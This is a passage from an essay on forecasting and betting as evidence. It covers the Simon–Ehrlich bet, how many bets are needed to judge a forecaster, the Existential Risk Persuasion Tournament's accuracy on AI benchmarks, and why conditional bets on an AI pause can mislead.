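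But the later analysis doesn't vindicate Ehrlich either. Ten-year windows that start a year apart share nine years of price changes, so the hundred or so windows contain only about ten separate decades. Winning six decades out of ten is about what one would expect from tossing a coin. So metal prices over ten years are a weak test of either man's theory. Suppose such prices fall in 60% of decades if Simon is right and 40% if Ehrlich is. A fall in prices then favors Simon by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a reader who began undecided should have ended only 60% confident in him.

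Simon and Ehrlich later failed to agree on a better test. In 1995 Simon offered to bet that almost any measure of human welfare would improve. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider instead proposed a bet on 15 trends that they expected to get worse, including global temperature and the amount of farmland per person. Simon refused because these trends described the environment, and his claim was about how well people would live. He might have agreed with Ehrlich about most of the 15, but they disagreed about whether those trends would make people worse off. Neither proposal tested that directly.

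### How long does a track record have to be?

If a single bet can mislead, the obvious remedy is to ask for many. In May 2022 a forum user called Jotto999 did this in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, which criticised Yudkowsky for implying that he had a good record of forecasting AI. Jotto999 argued that to earn that kind of credit, a forecaster has to publish predictions beforehand, make them clear enough that people can agree on what happened, attach probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck and selective memory.

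This standard is hard to dispute for anyone who claims to have a record, but public bets on AI almost never meet it, even when the bettors behave well. Yudkowsky lost two bets in 2016, one of them on AlphaGo, and did better than Christiano on the Olympiad in 2025. Three results in nine years are far too few to judge his skill.

A few more bets wouldn't help much. Suppose a skilled bettor wins 60% of her even-money bets and an unskilled one wins 50%. The skilled bettor has a 63% chance of winning at least six bets out of ten, and the unskilled one has a 38% chance, so hearing only that someone won at least six out of ten should barely change your opinion of their skill. You would have to watch about 150 independent bets, which would take about 150 years at one settled bet a year, to expect evidence of 20 to 1 in the skilled bettor's favour.

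So one could reasonably reply to Jotto999 that a handful of bets is weak evidence of forecasting skill, and that someone shouldn't lose credit just for having few. But forecasters can also publish probabilities for hundreds of questions on a site such as Metaculus with little effort, and Yudkowsky's critics could fairly ask why he hadn't. Turner complained that Yudkowsky's view made few distinctive near-term predictions, and a forecaster who makes few predictions gives other people few chances to judge his skill.

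### Did the accurate forecasters agree about extinction?

A long record would be most useful if people who are good at predicting the next few years were also better judges of the distant future. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, partly tests this. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

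Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's summary, gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results on three benchmarks and the Olympiad. One of the benchmarks, QuALITY, tests how well a model understands long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
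|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating these as four independent bets between the groups would have given the experts log₂(8.6/2.3), or about 1.9 bits of credit, on the Olympiad alone and about 6 bits over all four. A reader who started out trusting both groups equally would then trust the experts about 65 times as much.

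On new climate technology, however, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Over all the questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Perhaps the experts understood AI better, or perhaps they expected fast progress everywhere and happened to be right about AI. We can't tell which from four correlated results, and we couldn't tell from a list of bets that were all about AI either.

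The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of AI risk that others could adopt.

This weakens one reader's argument about the adversarial collaboration. The reader thought that a complicated argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records was an extremely strong sign that the argument wasn't good enough. Such a failure is still some evidence against the argument, particularly because the concerned group might have personal reasons to believe its work was important. But superforecasters gave Olympiad gold only a 2.3% chance, so their reputation for accuracy on other subjects is a poor reason to defer to them about AI. The tournament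 gives no better reason to defer to people who are more worried.

Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions, despite the missing correlation. Most participants were already good forecasters, and the groups differed little in accuracy. Individually, they failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. With so little variation in skill and only 38 questions, luck can easily hide a real relationship. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

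No one can yet check whether the accurate forecasters are right about extinction, either. The study shows only that they disagree with one another about it. If they had all agreed on a low estimate, people would have had to decide whether being good at three-year forecasts qualified someone to make a 78-year one.

### Claims that no milestone can test

Some of the most important disagreements about AI are about what a policy would do, not when AI will reach a milestone. Two people may accept the same odds on when AI will win each contest and automate each job, but disagree about whether governments should pause development. One wants a pause, expecting researchers to use the extra time to make AI safer. The other thinks a pause would make things worse, because careless developers would catch up, or computing power would accumulate until progress resumed dangerously fast.

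Whether a pause would help depends on how two futures compare, and only one of them will happen. If governments pause and humanity survives, opponents can say it would have survived anyway, and if it survives without a pause, supporters can say it was lucky.

The parties could make two conditional bets, one on what happens if governments pause AI development and another on what happens if they don't, and cancel whichever one doesn't apply. The odds would show how dangerous people thought each future was. But they can make a useful policy look harmful, because governments are more likely to pause when AI already looks dangerous.

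Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or calm. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 40% in the alarming case and 4% in the calm one. A pause halves the risk in both. Governments pause 90% of the time if AI is alarming and 10% of the time if it is calm. The chance of catastrophe is then

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2% if governments pause,

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6% if they don't.

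Well-informed bettors would give correct odds on both bets, but those odds would make a pause look more than twice as dangerous as no pause, even though a pause halves the risk. This distortion would disappear only if governments decided at random whether to pause.

Bettors can still test parts of the argument. They might bet on whether China would sign an agreement, whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre in a trial, or whether safety researchers would solve a specified problem during a six-month pause at one company. A supporter of a pause who lost all three bets would have good reason to reconsider. But two people who agreed on all three questions, and on how much a pause would reduce the risk, might still disagree about whether that reduction was worth a ten-year delay in new medicines.
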